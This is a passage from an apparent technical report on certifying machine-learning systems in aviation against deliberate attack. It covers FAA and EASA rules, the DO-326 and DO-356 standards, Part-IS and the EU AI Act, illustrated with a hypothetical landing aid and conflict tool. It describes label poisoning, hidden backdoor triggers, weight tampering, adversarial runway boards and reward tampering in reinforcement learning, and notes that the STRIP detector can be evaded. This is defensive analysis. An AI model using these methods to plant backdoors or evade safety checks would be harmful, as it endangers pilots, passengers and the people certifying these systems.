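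The FAA proposed a similar rule in August 2024 for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it is well behind schedule. In June 2025 an FAA representative told a standards meeting that the rule was on track for January 2026, according to minutes published by the US standards body RTCA (2025). On 1 June 2026 the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, still described the rule as a proposal on 16 July, and public reports since then show no final version.

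Meanwhile the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for one aircraft design with a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover. Under the procedure GAO describes, the applicant prepares a risk assessment for each security condition, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture. The applicant must reduce the risks to the FAA's satisfaction and test the protections on a prototype.

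ARSA (2026), a US association of repair stations, lists a recent example of FAA special conditions, for a Honeywell modification of the Boeing 757-200 that lets outside networks reach previously isolated electronic systems. The FAA wrote them because of these new connections. A landing aid with a poisoned model might add no connections, so it would not necessarily prompt the FAA to write special conditions.

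Neither CS 25.1319 nor the FAA's proposal covers the small aircraft that uses the landing aid. The FAA addresses cybersecurity in new small aeroplane designs through its general requirements for how equipment functions and how safely it fails, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024).

### Standards that show compliance

Two standards explain how to carry out the security work on an aircraft. DO-326 sets out the process, including what the developer must assess and what evidence the authority should receive. DO-356 describes the methods. RTCA publishes both, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes them as ED-202 and ED-203.

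Revision B of DO-326, published in September 2024, added material on testing security measures and analysing the effect of changes. DO-356 is still at revision A. In June 2025 the committee agreed to skip a planned limited update and prepare a revision B instead. AMC 20-42 recognises the A revisions of both standards (Papageorgiou, 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*). EASA is preparing a new AMC 20-42 that will recognise DO-326B, but as of June 2025 it had no release date. A developer that wants to use DO-326B in Europe should therefore agree this with EASA first.

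DO-356 also defines the security assurance level (SAL), which resembles the DAL but applies to the measures that protect against attack. A higher SAL requires more rigorous work to keep vulnerabilities out of a measure's design, code and tests. Threat conditions are the effects that an attack could have on the aircraft or the people in it, and SAL 3 is for protection against the more severe ones.

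ASTM, another US standards body, wrote a shorter document for small aeroplanes, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023), also known as F3532. Developers can apply it without the RTCA standards. The FAA planned to accept either F3532 or the RTCA standards for small aeroplanes and helicopters once ASTM had published an update in 2025.

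Engineers still disagree about how far to relax the requirements for new kinds of aircraft. EUROCAE has been adapting its standards for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Members of its main security committee objected to how the draft tailored the assurance levels, according to the Aerospace Industries Association.

### Rules for organisations

Part-IS consists of two EU regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 covers airports and companies that design or produce aircraft and equipment, and has applied since October 2025. Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance companies, training organisations and air traffic service providers, and has applied since February 2026.

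Each organisation must run an information security management system, which is a documented way of finding and controlling its security risks. The main duties listed in EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) include identifying everything that could be exposed to these risks, identifying links with other organisations that could create exposure, treating the risks and detecting security events. An organisation that poses no information security risk to aviation safety can apply for an exemption, but it must support its application with a risk assessment.

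Part-IS is important for machine-learning models because it covers more than the aircraft. EASA's guidance includes every role, process and information system that could contribute to a safety problem, which should include a developer's training computers, labelling accounts and data stores.

The guidance also connects security work to safety work. Safety engineers set a limit on the likelihood of a successful attack, based on how serious its effect would be. Security engineers estimate the likelihood with the protections in place, and the two groups repeat the exercise until the estimate is within the limit. They must also consider how uncertain the estimate is, which may be the most important consideration for a backdoor.

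The United States has no close equivalent to Part-IS. The Transportation Security Administration requires airports and airlines to protect critical systems, but exempts anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness. At the RTCA meeting, an FAA representative said the agency would probably produce its own version of Part-IS.

### How the risk assessment works

Because a deliberate attack has no meaningful failure rate, ASTM defines risk as a function of an event's severity and its level of threat, which is lower when the protection is more effective. If T is the level of threat and S the severity, the developer can accept a risk when

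T ≤ T_max(S)

Here T_max is the highest acceptable level of threat for that severity, so it is lower for a catastrophic effect than for a minor one. The levels are ordered categories such as "low" and "high". Engineers judge T from the access and skill an attacker would need and the protections they would have to get past.

The following example assesses two attacks on the landing aid, using invented ratings. In the poisoning attack, someone steals a labelling contractor's password and moves the runway corners by ten pixels in all 200 training pictures of one small airport. In the tampering attack, an intruder alters the model's weights on a maintenance laptop before a mechanic loads them.

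#### Assets and boundary

ASTM's practice requires the developer to document all data that cross the aeroplane's security perimeter, the boundary between its systems and everything outside. The record covers the physical route, such as Wi-Fi or a cable, and the programs at each end. Software and databases loaded in the field count as a connection, so the assessment includes model weights loaded from a laptop.

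The model's weights cross this perimeter, but the labels used to train them never do, so the developer draws a second boundary around the training environment. The assets inside it include the labels, the labelling accounts and the program that collects the finished labels.

#### Threat condition and severity

Both attacks could cause the same threat condition, in which the display guides the pilot below the correct approach path while the validity flag shows no fault. The camera's 60-degree field of view spans 2,000 pixels, so a ten-pixel shift equals 0.3 degrees. If the model learned the whole shift, a pilot who followed the display would fly a 2.7-degree approach instead of a 3-degree one. At 2 km from the runway, the aircraft would be about 94 metres above runway level instead of 105. Altered weights could produce a larger error at every airport.

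Suppose the developer rates this effect as major, the severity that corresponds to the landing aid's DAL C, because the pilot can see the runway in daylight. The 2023 edition of F3532 requires the full assessment only for hazardous and catastrophic effects, so the developer could stop after documenting the preliminary assessment.

EASA currently accepts models only at levels C and D, where the worst accidental failure is major or minor. If an attack can do no more harm than an accident, no model that EASA would accept today needs a full security assessment under that edition's threshold. But an attacker can choose the worst moment, defeat the validity flag as well, or use the landing aid to reach a more critical system connected to it, so the developer should rate the attack separately. ASTM planned to revise its thresholds in the 2025 edition, so the cut-off may have changed.

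#### Attack paths and level of threat

A cautious developer would next consider two attack paths. In the poisoning path, an attacker uses a stolen password to corrupt the label store, and the corruption passes through the training run and the signed model to the aircraft. Without controls, the level of threat is high because the attacker needs only one password and no special skill. In the tampering path, an attacker alters the software part in the hangar or through malware on the laptop, and the altered part reaches the aircraft unit. This takes more knowledge, but a crude change to the weights would be easy, so we assume that the level of threat is also high.

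Suppose also that the developer accepts a major effect only if the level of threat is low. Both paths then need controls, and in this example the first set of controls is not enough for either path.

| Step | Poisoned labels | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Level of threat without controls | High | High |
| First control | A second person labels every picture independently. | The laptop verifies the supplier's signature before loading. |
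| Path still open | An administrator can change both sets of labels. | An intruder can use a different loader that checks nothing. |
| Level of threat now | Moderate | Moderate |
| Added control | Labellers sign their work with personal keys, and the training program rejects anything unsigned. | The aircraft unit verifies the signature itself. |
| Level of threat now | Low | Low |
| Decision | Accept, if the tests succeed | Accept, if the tests succeed |

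#### Assurance levels and tests

The developer next decides how carefully to build each control. Suppose it assigns security assurance level (SAL) 2 to the signature check in the aircraft unit, since nothing after that check would stop an altered file. Engineers then write security requirements for the check, review its design and code, and have other people try to defeat it. They might change one bit of the weights, sign the file with the wrong key, use a revoked certificate or load an old version, and the unit has to reject the file each time.

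Assigning a SAL to the second labeller is harder. F3532 counts procedures as security measures, but a person comparing pictures has no code to review. The developer can still measure how well the procedure works by secretly shifting some labels and counting how many the comparison finds. If it finds all 50 of 50 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6%:

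(1 − 0.06)^50 ≈ 0.05

That is good enough against this attack, because the attacker has to get many shifted labels past the comparison and the developer needs to notice only a few. The calculation assumes that misses are independent of each other, so it does not apply if the attacker controls both labelling accounts.

If a test fails, the developer changes the control and reassesses the path. If all tests pass, the developer records the remaining risk and submits the evidence to the authority.

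### Ground systems

The conflict tool comes under different rules. Developers of air traffic software often follow DO-278A, also published as ED-109A, which is the ground counterpart of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association warned that there was no equivalent security standard for ground software developed to DO-278A. Industry committees were writing broader standards to support Part-IS, but these would not apply to the development of individual applications.

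The gap is narrower in Europe, but it does not appear to have closed. EUROCAE's ED-205A describes a process for assessing the security of air traffic ground systems. EU rules adopted in 2023 require makers of important air traffic equipment to obtain a certificate from EASA or declare that the equipment complies. A tool that controllers use to keep aircraft apart would probably need a certificate.

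Both mainly concern the equipment or system as a whole. Neither appears to provide security assurance levels for how rigorously the conflict tool's supplier should build and test a single application. The supplier could borrow the levels in DO-356, but they are intended for aircraft. Part-IS requires the control centre to manage the risk from its suppliers but doesn't specify how to develop a secure model.

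In the United States, the FAA has a security authorisation process for the air traffic systems it operates, and its handbook for the process follows NIST's risk management framework. Staff rate the harm that losing a system or its data would cause, select and test controls, decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and then monitor the system. GAO found that this process matched all the key practices it had identified from federal and industry guidance.

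GAO found several gaps in how the FAA carries out its security process, even though the process is sound on paper. The agency had fully achieved only three of its seven objectives for protecting its networks and systems. Its plan to verify every user and device, including those already inside the network, gave no details for its research and development computers. GAO expects the modernisation of air traffic control to depend on testing technologies such as machine learning. If the FAA trains or tests models on those research computers, the missing details are a weakness in the security of the training environment.

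The conflict tool's inputs are also exposed. A second audit, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from false and jammed radio signals and could not detect all such threats in real time. It also found weak authentication in text messages between pilots and controllers, so an attacker could, for example, send a false cancellation of a clearance.

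### Attacks that fit the method

The worked example was straightforward for altered weights because they enter the aircraft through a loader, in a file whose signature can be checked. Standards committees already discuss such protection. At the RTCA meeting, members wanted cryptographic checks on loadable software and noted that older equipment might need another device to perform them.

Existing rules can also cover physical access to a network, where an inspector can see whether a lock is in place. In February 2026, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) required operators of certain jets to install locking features on network interfaces after discrepancies had appeared in the existing ones.

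Stolen accounts, malicious libraries and unprotected data stores fit reasonably well too, because they are familiar problems in any software company.

### Where the method strains

The method becomes harder to apply when the attack leaves a flaw inside the model. Security engineers normally reduce the risk from a vulnerability by finding and correcting the fault. A backdoor is in the weights rather than the code, so assigning a high SAL to the program that runs the model would not help reviewers find it. After discovering the backdoor, the developer would still have to find the poisoned data or component, retrain the model and test it again.

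Engineers usually analyse the effect of a change by comparing the old and new versions and concentrating on the parts that differ. But retraining a model with a few hundred extra pictures can change nearly every weight, and comparing the weights will not show which behaviour has changed. The new material on changes in DO-326B may still help the developer organise the analysis.

The attack may also have happened years before anyone assesses the aircraft. If a contractor labelled the pictures in 2023 and the developer starts its security assessment in 2026, a new rule that two people must label each picture protects only future work. The developer must still have the old pictures relabelled or treat them as untrusted. F3532 also starts from connections to the aircraft, so a developer can state that the security requirements do not apply to a system with no inbound data connection. A landing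 aid whose model is permanently installed at the factory might qualify, even though its training data may have passed through many networks.

Some of the people who help build a machine-learning system work outside the approved organisations. Part-IS requires the landing aid's developer to examine its links with others, and the developer can write security duties into the labelling contractor's contract. But the developer may have no contract with whoever published its pretrained image model, and it remains responsible for that model even though it cannot inspect the model's history. General EU law fills only part of this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements but exempts products certified under EASA's rules, according to the Aerospace Industries Association.

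Testing causes the greatest difficulty. The signature check performs one function, and engineers can design tests for each way it might fail, but the landing aid accepts any picture the camera can produce. Even a grey picture of 100 × 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A team that finds no trigger therefore can't rule one out, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no practical test could determine whether one exists.

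The standards also leave out some attacks that matter for models. The ASTM practice includes forged data in its definition of IUEI but excludes physical attacks. It is unclear whether the definition covers a misleading board beside the runway, which is a physical object but works by supplying a false picture. The practice also excludes satellite navigation, ground navigation aids and ADS-B position broadcasts because other rules cover them. A camera-based traffic detector that cross-checked its results against ADS-B could therefore depend on data that its own security assessment did not examine.

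Severity ratings also don't account for the number of aircraft affected, because F3532 defines a threat condition by its effect on "the aeroplane or its occupants". A poisoned model could produce wrong outputs across a whole fleet on the same day, but the rating would be the same as for one aircraft.

### Are small additions enough?

A developer could reasonably keep the existing process and add a few items to it. The definition of IUEI already covers forged data and unauthorised changes to information, so it covers most poisoning. Part-IS already applies to the training environment. The developer could add data, labels, pretrained models and weights to its list of assets, trace attack paths back to the first picture it collected, and treat every outside source as an interface. The Aerospace Industries Association expects existing processes to handle most of the risks that models share with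 other software, such as faults in the code that handles outside inputs.

The record of attacks is another reason for caution about new rules. GAO reported in July 2026 that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, although Longo and colleagues argue that one on TCAS has already happened. Every new requirement takes engineers away from other safety work. A separate security process for models could also overlap with the existing one and leave some faults that neither team handles.

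The association nevertheless concluded in 2024 that existing standards might help secure a machine-learning application on the aircraft but were insufficient overall. It warned that without specific guidance a developer might be unable to show compliance, and the authority could not then certify the system. The association's members build aircraft and avionics, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles to their own products.

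Some of that criticism is out of date in Europe, because Part-IS now applies and obliges developers to consider their training environments. Data remain a weak point even for conventional systems. At the RTCA meeting in 2025, a Honeywell engineer complained that current security documents did not cover databases adequately. The committee has been preparing a report on minimum security for data that could affect an aircraft's safety.

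Small additions should be enough to protect the weights once the developer has signed them, since the existing methods already work for other loadable software. Poisoning needs more, because the current process requires developers to assess whether someone could have planted a backdoor but gives no agreed basis for rating that threat. One developer might rate it as low after screening its data, while another might rate it as high because screening can miss a well-designed trigger. Both could defend their ratings to an authority, which would have no common standard for choosing between them.

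## Which controls for machine learning has aviation guidance proposed?

The Aerospace Industries Association asked for a common standard in February 2024, and EASA published security objectives for machine learning a month later. An industry standard and rules that would make such objectives binding were still in preparation in early October 2026.

### What the industry asked for

The Aerospace Industries Association named four threats to models. The first is data poisoning. The second, "bias introduction", is similar but pushes the outputs in one direction without taking over the whole model. For example, a contractor could shift every labelled runway corner the same way. The third, the "model logic threat", is extraction, which the association thought attackers might use to influence later training. The fourth, "model bypassing", is keeping the system from calling the model.

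The association's list of four does not include evasion. Bypassing is the closest item, but in an evasion attack the model still runs and gives a wrong answer. Standards that covered only these four could leave the landing aid vulnerable to a misleading board beside the runway.

The association's main complaint was that the committees writing the certification standard, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, were dealing only with unintentional errors. It wanted the first issue of the standard to cover deliberate attacks too. Authorities normally judge a design against the requirements in force when the developer applied, so a chapter on security added later would not automatically apply to systems already approved.

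The association wanted the standard to protect models on aircraft and on the ground, as well as the environment where developers train them. It also asked for assurance levels specific to machine learning, so that developers would protect a critical model's training data more rigorously than a minor model's.

The association also asked for guidance on how a supplier could provide assurance when a model takes over part of the work that people do now. In our example, the control centre has no certified software that predicts conflicts twenty minutes ahead, so assurance comes from the controllers' training and licences. Once the conflict tool takes over part of that work, the assurance for that part has to come from another source.

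### EASA's three security objectives

EASA publishes its early thinking in concept papers. Issue 02 appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, in which a person and the system work as a team. Both example systems would probably be Level 1, since a pilot or controller makes every decision.

EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and the paper has no legal force by itself. EASA can apply it to a particular project through special conditions or a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle how to handle an unusual feature. Each objective states a result the developer should achieve. Most come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are EASA's suggestions for achieving it.

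Three objectives deal with information security:

- **IS-01:** For each AI-based system and its data sets, identify the security risks that could affect safety, including threats that machine learning introduces.
- **IS-02:** Document how the project will reduce those risks.
- **IS-03:** Verify that the security controls are effective enough to bring the risks to an acceptable level.

ASTM's practice for small aeroplanes starts from connections to the aircraft, which leaves a gap. IS-01 partly fills it by including the words "and its data sets", so a developer that follows IS-01 has to assess the landing aid's labels even though they never leave the training environment.

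For IS-01, EASA suggests that the developer consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. It warns against treating an oracle attack as merely a loss of intellectual property, because the attacker can use what they learn about the model to design a more harmful attack. The landing aid's developer might therefore restrict the maintenance port's outputs for safety reasons, even with no commercial secrets to protect.

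EASA does not explicitly include bypassing in these suggestions, and the association did not name evasion. A developer would do better to combine the two lists than to rely on either alone. The developer should also add attacks that change weights in memory, because an attacker can alter a model after loading even if the model passed every check on its data.

For IS-02, EASA relies on *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a December 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA refers developers to the report's table of threats and to the part of its controls table that is specific to machine learning. Developers apply these controls in addition to ordinary ones such as access control. EASA notes that some of the machine-learning controls appear to match its own objectives for learning assurance, its term for the evidence that a model's data and training were controlled and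 that the model performs as required.

EASA used ENISA's work instead of writing a separate catalogue, so avionics companies can draw on experience from other industries. But ENISA's list dates from 2021, before much of the research on poisoning, extraction and bit flips described in earlier sections. It was also written for machine learning in general, so the landing aid's developer cannot use it to work out how far from a runway a trigger would have to be visible. EASA says its own set of threats will change as attacks evolve and will differ between applications.

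Verification under IS-03 can take place at any suitable step in development. EASA gives STRIP as an example of a poisoning check that developers could run before a model enters service. STRIP blends a suspect image with others to see whether the model's answer stays the same. A normal test set contains no triggers, so it makes more sense to run STRIP on the stored training images, although this would miss triggers that a training program added only in memory.

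### When has a model passed?

For evasion attacks, EASA points to learning-management objective LM-13, under which the developer should verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. The security chapter refers to the adversarial cases in LM-13's means of compliance. Under objective IMP-10, the developer should repeat the robustness check on the inference model, which matters because pruning and quantising can change how the model responds to an altered image.

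The developer chooses the pass mark. Objective LM-02 asks it to set measures of robustness and acceptable levels for them, and DA-02 asks it to write down the security requirements for the AI/ML constituent. For the landing aid, one requirement might be

max |f̂(x + δ; w) − f̂(x; w)| ≤ d, over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε

for every test picture x. Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel and d is the largest shift allowed in the runway's predicted position. Suppose the developer sets d at three pixels. With a 60-degree view spread over 2,000 pixels, that equals 0.09 degrees. If the shift is vertical, a pilot who followed the display would be about 3 metres too low at 2 km from the runway, which seems tolerable. Ten pixels would put the aircraft about 10.5 metres too low.

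Testing with an attack program gives only a lower bound on the largest shift an attack can cause, while a mathematical proof gives an upper bound. If the worst attack found shifts the model's estimate of the runway's position by two pixels and the best available proof rules out shifts above nine, nobody knows whether the model meets a three-pixel limit. A developer that reported only the attack result would appear to pass, although a better attack might shift the estimate by six pixels.

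The choice of ε is just as important, and the developer needs a separate requirement for large changes to a few pixels, such as those a board beside the runway would cause. EASA's objectives don't specify any of this, so two developers could claim to satisfy LM-13 after tests of very different difficulty, and the authority would have to judge each case separately.

### Assurance objectives that also help against attackers

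Several of EASA's other objectives were written mainly to control errors, but they can also make an attack harder to carry out or easier to discover. EASA asks developers to keep versions, baselines and change records for the data and models. These records would let the landing aid's developer find which models were trained on labels from a stolen account. EASA also asks developers to identify every conversion of the model after training and verify that none has adversely altered the model's properties. This check would catch crude tampering with a conversion program.

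Objective LM-07 calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible. A developer could meet it by training several models and showing that they perform similarly. This is reasonable evidence that the training method doesn't depend on luck, but all the models could contain the same backdoor. Repeating the run on separate computers and requiring identical weights is more useful against an attacker, though this test is stricter than the objective's wording requires.

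EASA also has three objectives for reused models, which apply to the landing aid's pretrained network and to the trajectory model that the conflict tool's supplier bought. The developer should assess the impact of reusing the model, analyse whether its functions suit the new task, and prepare to deactivate unused functions.

The last of these works well for conventional software, where an engineer can find an unused menu or communication port and switch it off. A backdoor in a machine-learning model is also an unwanted function, but it has no separate section of code and does not appear in the supplier's documentation. A developer cannot deactivate a function without knowing it exists, so the analysis would mostly remove functions that the supplier had declared.

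EASA wants AI-based systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed performance, and to indicate the level of confidence in their outputs. Such monitoring would make the landing aid give a warning when its camera picks up fog that was absent from the training data. Like the detectors described earlier, it gives less protection against an attacker who keeps the picture looking ordinary.

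### What EASA expects of organisations

Under provision ORG-02, an organisation should assess security risks continuously throughout an AI application's design, production and operation. EASA connects this provision to Part-IS, the binding rules on information security for aviation organisations, and gives data poisoning during development as an example of a risk those rules require organisations to manage. Part-IS is probably the firmest legal basis for protecting training data in Europe today. If poisoning could affect aviation safety, an organisation would have to manage that risk even if it chose not to follow the concept paper.

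EASA lists two kinds of attack for organisations to consider. One is unauthorised alteration of the training, validation or test data.

The other is denial of service, which can result from data in a format the model cannot process or from a "sponge example", an input designed to make the model calculate for longer. The conflict tool's supplier would need to test for both, since a malformed track might stop the program and many false tracks might delay it.

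Two further provisions would help security, though they are not labelled as security measures. Under ORG-05, organisations should have a process through which suppliers, users and other outsiders can report possible vulnerabilities. A researcher who found that certain runway markings misled the landing aid would then know whom to tell. Under ORG-06, organisations should make safety-related AI systems open to audit by internal and external parties, including the authority. To meet ORG-06, the landing aid's developer should secure audit rights in its contract with the labelling company, because it might not get them after an incident.

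### How the demands change with risk

EASA scales most of its objectives by the AI level and by the assurance level of the item containing the model. These levels are largely independent. For example, a system that only assists a pilot can still be critical if the pilot depends on it.

Fields that use security assurance levels (SALs), such as aircraft certification, also scale the security objectives by SAL. Depending on the objective and the SAL, the developer must satisfy the objective with independence, satisfy it without independence, or negotiate with the authority about whether to satisfy it. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. For the landing aid's labels, a security engineer from another team might plant the false labels that the second labeller is supposed to catch.

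Air traffic applications have no obvious SAL to use. Until other fields have their own guidance, EASA allows them to use the principles of AMC 20-42, its accepted method for assessing aircraft security risks. The conflict tool's supplier could follow the same sequence of identifying risks, reducing them and verifying the result, but it would still have to agree with the authority on how rigorous each step should be.

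EASA is also stricter about ground systems than about aircraft. It will initially accept models at DAL C and D on aircraft but excludes those at software assurance levels 1 and 2 on the ground. In EASA's comparison of the scales, software assurance level 2 corresponds to DAL C. A conflict tool at level 2 would therefore be excluded, while the landing aid would not. This limit reduces the harm that an attack on the first approved ground models could cause, regardless of how good their security controls are.

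If a developer cannot fully meet EASA's objectives for learning assurance and explainability, it may compensate with "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor that switches off the model and hands over to a conventional system. EASA does not allow this mitigation to compensate for unmet security objectives.

The conflict tool's supplier could still include the older alarm among the measures under IS-02, provided that it assessed how an attacker might defeat both the tool and the alarm. Having the alarm would not excuse the supplier from the security assessment.

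### EASA's doubts about the available protections

EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection for machine learning has proved effective in all cases. It concludes that a model's initial level of protection "may degrade more rapidly" than that of standard aviation technology. Developers should therefore design systems to be resilient and to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

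This makes IS-03 difficult to interpret. If no protection works in all cases, a developer cannot show that a control is effective without naming the attack. The developer can show, for example, that two-person labelling exposes a ten-pixel shift made by one contractor, or that a detector finds a particular trigger. The authority then has to decide whether those attacks represent what a real attacker would try.

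There is a good argument for letting developers choose the tests. If a regulation specified a backdoor detector and threshold, attackers would know what they had to evade, and researchers have already designed backdoors that defeat the detector STRIP. If the regulation instead required an effective method, developers could replace an outdated one without waiting for a new rule.

However, open objectives create a lot of work for the authority's engineers, and companies may benefit from choosing easy tests. A compromise would standardise the form of the evidence and leave the methods open. The developer could state what access and knowledge it assumes the attacker has, let a separate team design attacks with full knowledge of the controls, and report every successful attack along with the largest resulting error. The authority could then compare two landing aids even if their developers had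 used different defences. EASA's objectives do not require this reporting, but they allow an authority to ask for it in a particular project.

### From concept paper to regulation

EASA began turning its guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (November 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, intended first for the aviation fields identified in the EU AI Act and possibly for others later.

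The proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal will apply to the regulations for each field. EASA's terms of reference for the work list regulations on ground equipment, aerodromes and drone traffic services, as well as Part-IS. Because Part-IS is included, EASA could connect the AI framework directly to organisations' existing security duties.

In November 2025, EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation to three months of public comment. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. On 10 September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA's responses were pending and the second proposal was still to come. Neither proposal therefore binds the developers of the landing aid or the conflict tool yet.

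In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites its title as "Guidance for safety-related artificial intelligence applications", which drops the earlier reference to Level 1 and 2 machine learning. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the issue as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. EASA does not appear to have published a final version yet.

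Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. Each addition changes what an attacker could target.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a reward or penalty for the results. There may be no labels to falsify, but an attacker can alter the simulator or the rule that sets the penalties. Suppose developers train a collision-avoidance model with a penalty of 1 for turning and 1,000 for a collision, and a turn always prevents the collision. If p is the probability of a collision without a turn, the model should turn when

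1,000p > 1, or p > 0.1%

If someone reduces the collision penalty to 100 for one rare type of encounter, the model will wait until p exceeds 1%. Its behaviour in all other encounters stays the same, so the change would be hard to detect from average performance. Engineers can review the penalty rule line by line, which makes this attack easier to find than a trigger hidden in pictures. An attacker might instead make the simulated aircraft in those encounters slightly easier to avoid, which would be harder to notice.

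Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and facts. An attacker could cause as much damage by altering a rule as by altering a neural network's weights, but a reviewer can read the rule and ask why it is there. Familiar methods of tracing requirements and reviewing changes therefore work better for symbolic AI than for neural networks.

Level 3 means advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be at a remote location or absent. This removes a protection that both example systems depend on. If an aircraft used the landing aid to land itself with nobody on board, no pilot could compare the display with the runway. The developer would need an independent sensor or another automatic check instead, and stronger evidence that an attacker could not mislead both the landing aid and the check.

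EASA told a 2026 regional meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats and that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. This aim is clear, but developers also need to know what evidence would be enough to show that they have met it.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. Under the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

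*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both adversarial and non-adversarial factors can change a model's outputs, and that research on non-adversarial robustness often concerns differences between the training data and conditions in use. For the landing aid, unfamiliar haze is a non-adversarial problem and a board designed to mislead the camera is an adversarial one, so tests in ordinary bad weather would not satisfy both requirements.

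Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies indirectly to certified aircraft systems. Article 108 amends EU aviation law to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, which are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.

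Article 108 sets out what rule-makers are to consider when they write aviation rules, and those rules will set the requirements for developers. Until EASA and the Commission finish them, a developer seeking approval for the landing aid still works with existing certification requirements, Part-IS and any terms that EASA sets for the project.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), that is more detailed than Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It addresses cybersecurity for AI systems in general and covers data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which is nearly the same list as the Act's. A contents list from DIN, the German standards body, appears to belong to this draft and divides the measures into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

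That division could help aviation developers because several of the protections discussed so far aim only to prevent or detect attacks. To prepare for poisoning, the landing aid's developer would also have to plan how to warn operators, withdraw the affected model and train a clean one.

Companies that fall directly under the AI Act can use a harmonised standard to support a claim that they comply, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's official journal. Following prEN 18282 would not by itself earn the landing aid a certificate, because EASA judges the aid under aviation law. But EASA follows the committee that develops European AI standards and could adopt parts of its work. The draft's generality would still be a limitation, because the level of error acceptable in an office assistant is no guide to the level acceptable on final approach.

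### The joint standard and a separate security report

The certification standard that the Aerospace Industries Association wanted to influence is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committees released a draft for open consultation in 2025, according to the reference list of *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October 2026.

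EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for both ED-324 and a separate report, "Assessment of Information Security concerns for the development of AI-based Systems in Aviation". Both are drafts, and the report has no number yet. Supporting information and worked use cases for ED-324 are due in June 2027.

The separate report shows that the committee is now considering deliberate attacks, which addresses part of the association's complaint. It may still fall short of the association's request, which was to include protection in the first issue of the certification standard that developers would show compliance with. A report that assesses concerns can explain the threats and point out gaps, but developers can't normally claim compliance with it as they can with a standard.

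Security guidance could reasonably be kept separate from ED-324, because security methods change faster than methods for controlling errors and a separate document may be easier to revise. EUROCAE also has a committee for aircraft cybersecurity, and a second security process with different terms could confuse developers. With separate documents, however, a company might finish preparing its data and training its model under ED-324 before its security engineers examine either. Having two people label each picture would then mean repeating the labelling and training.

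Judging by WG-114's history, a full security standard could take roughly six years to follow from a report. The group published its statement of concerns about AI in December 2020 and aims to publish ED-324 six years later. On the same schedule, the security standard would appear around the end of 2032. It should be quicker, because DO-326 and DO-356 already provide a process for aircraft security. But neither document settles how to test a model for poisoning, which is the difficult part to agree on.

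### The American and British positions

The draft of the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. In other respects, it resembled EASA's approach. The FAA wanted to begin with low-risk applications and expected designers to protect against failures of AI, including improper learning. That advice could lead developers to add an independent check that also limits some attacks, but it would not lead them to ask whether a labeller was dishonest.

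The FAA's later work has gone furthest in individual projects, such as its agreement with Collins Aerospace on evidence for the altitude-recommendation function. Working project by project lets engineers settle requirements for a real product without first writing rules for every possible model, but other companies may learn little from the result, particularly about security measures that the applicant wants to keep confidential. The FAA's proposed cybersecurity rule would apply to attacks on large aeroplanes, including those that use machine-learning models, but it would not set out how to test a model for a backdoor.

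ARP6983 could bring the FAA's and EASA's approaches closer, since SAE and EUROCAE are writing it together. But if both authorities recognised the standard yet treated the security report differently, an avionics company might need two sets of evidence for the same training data.

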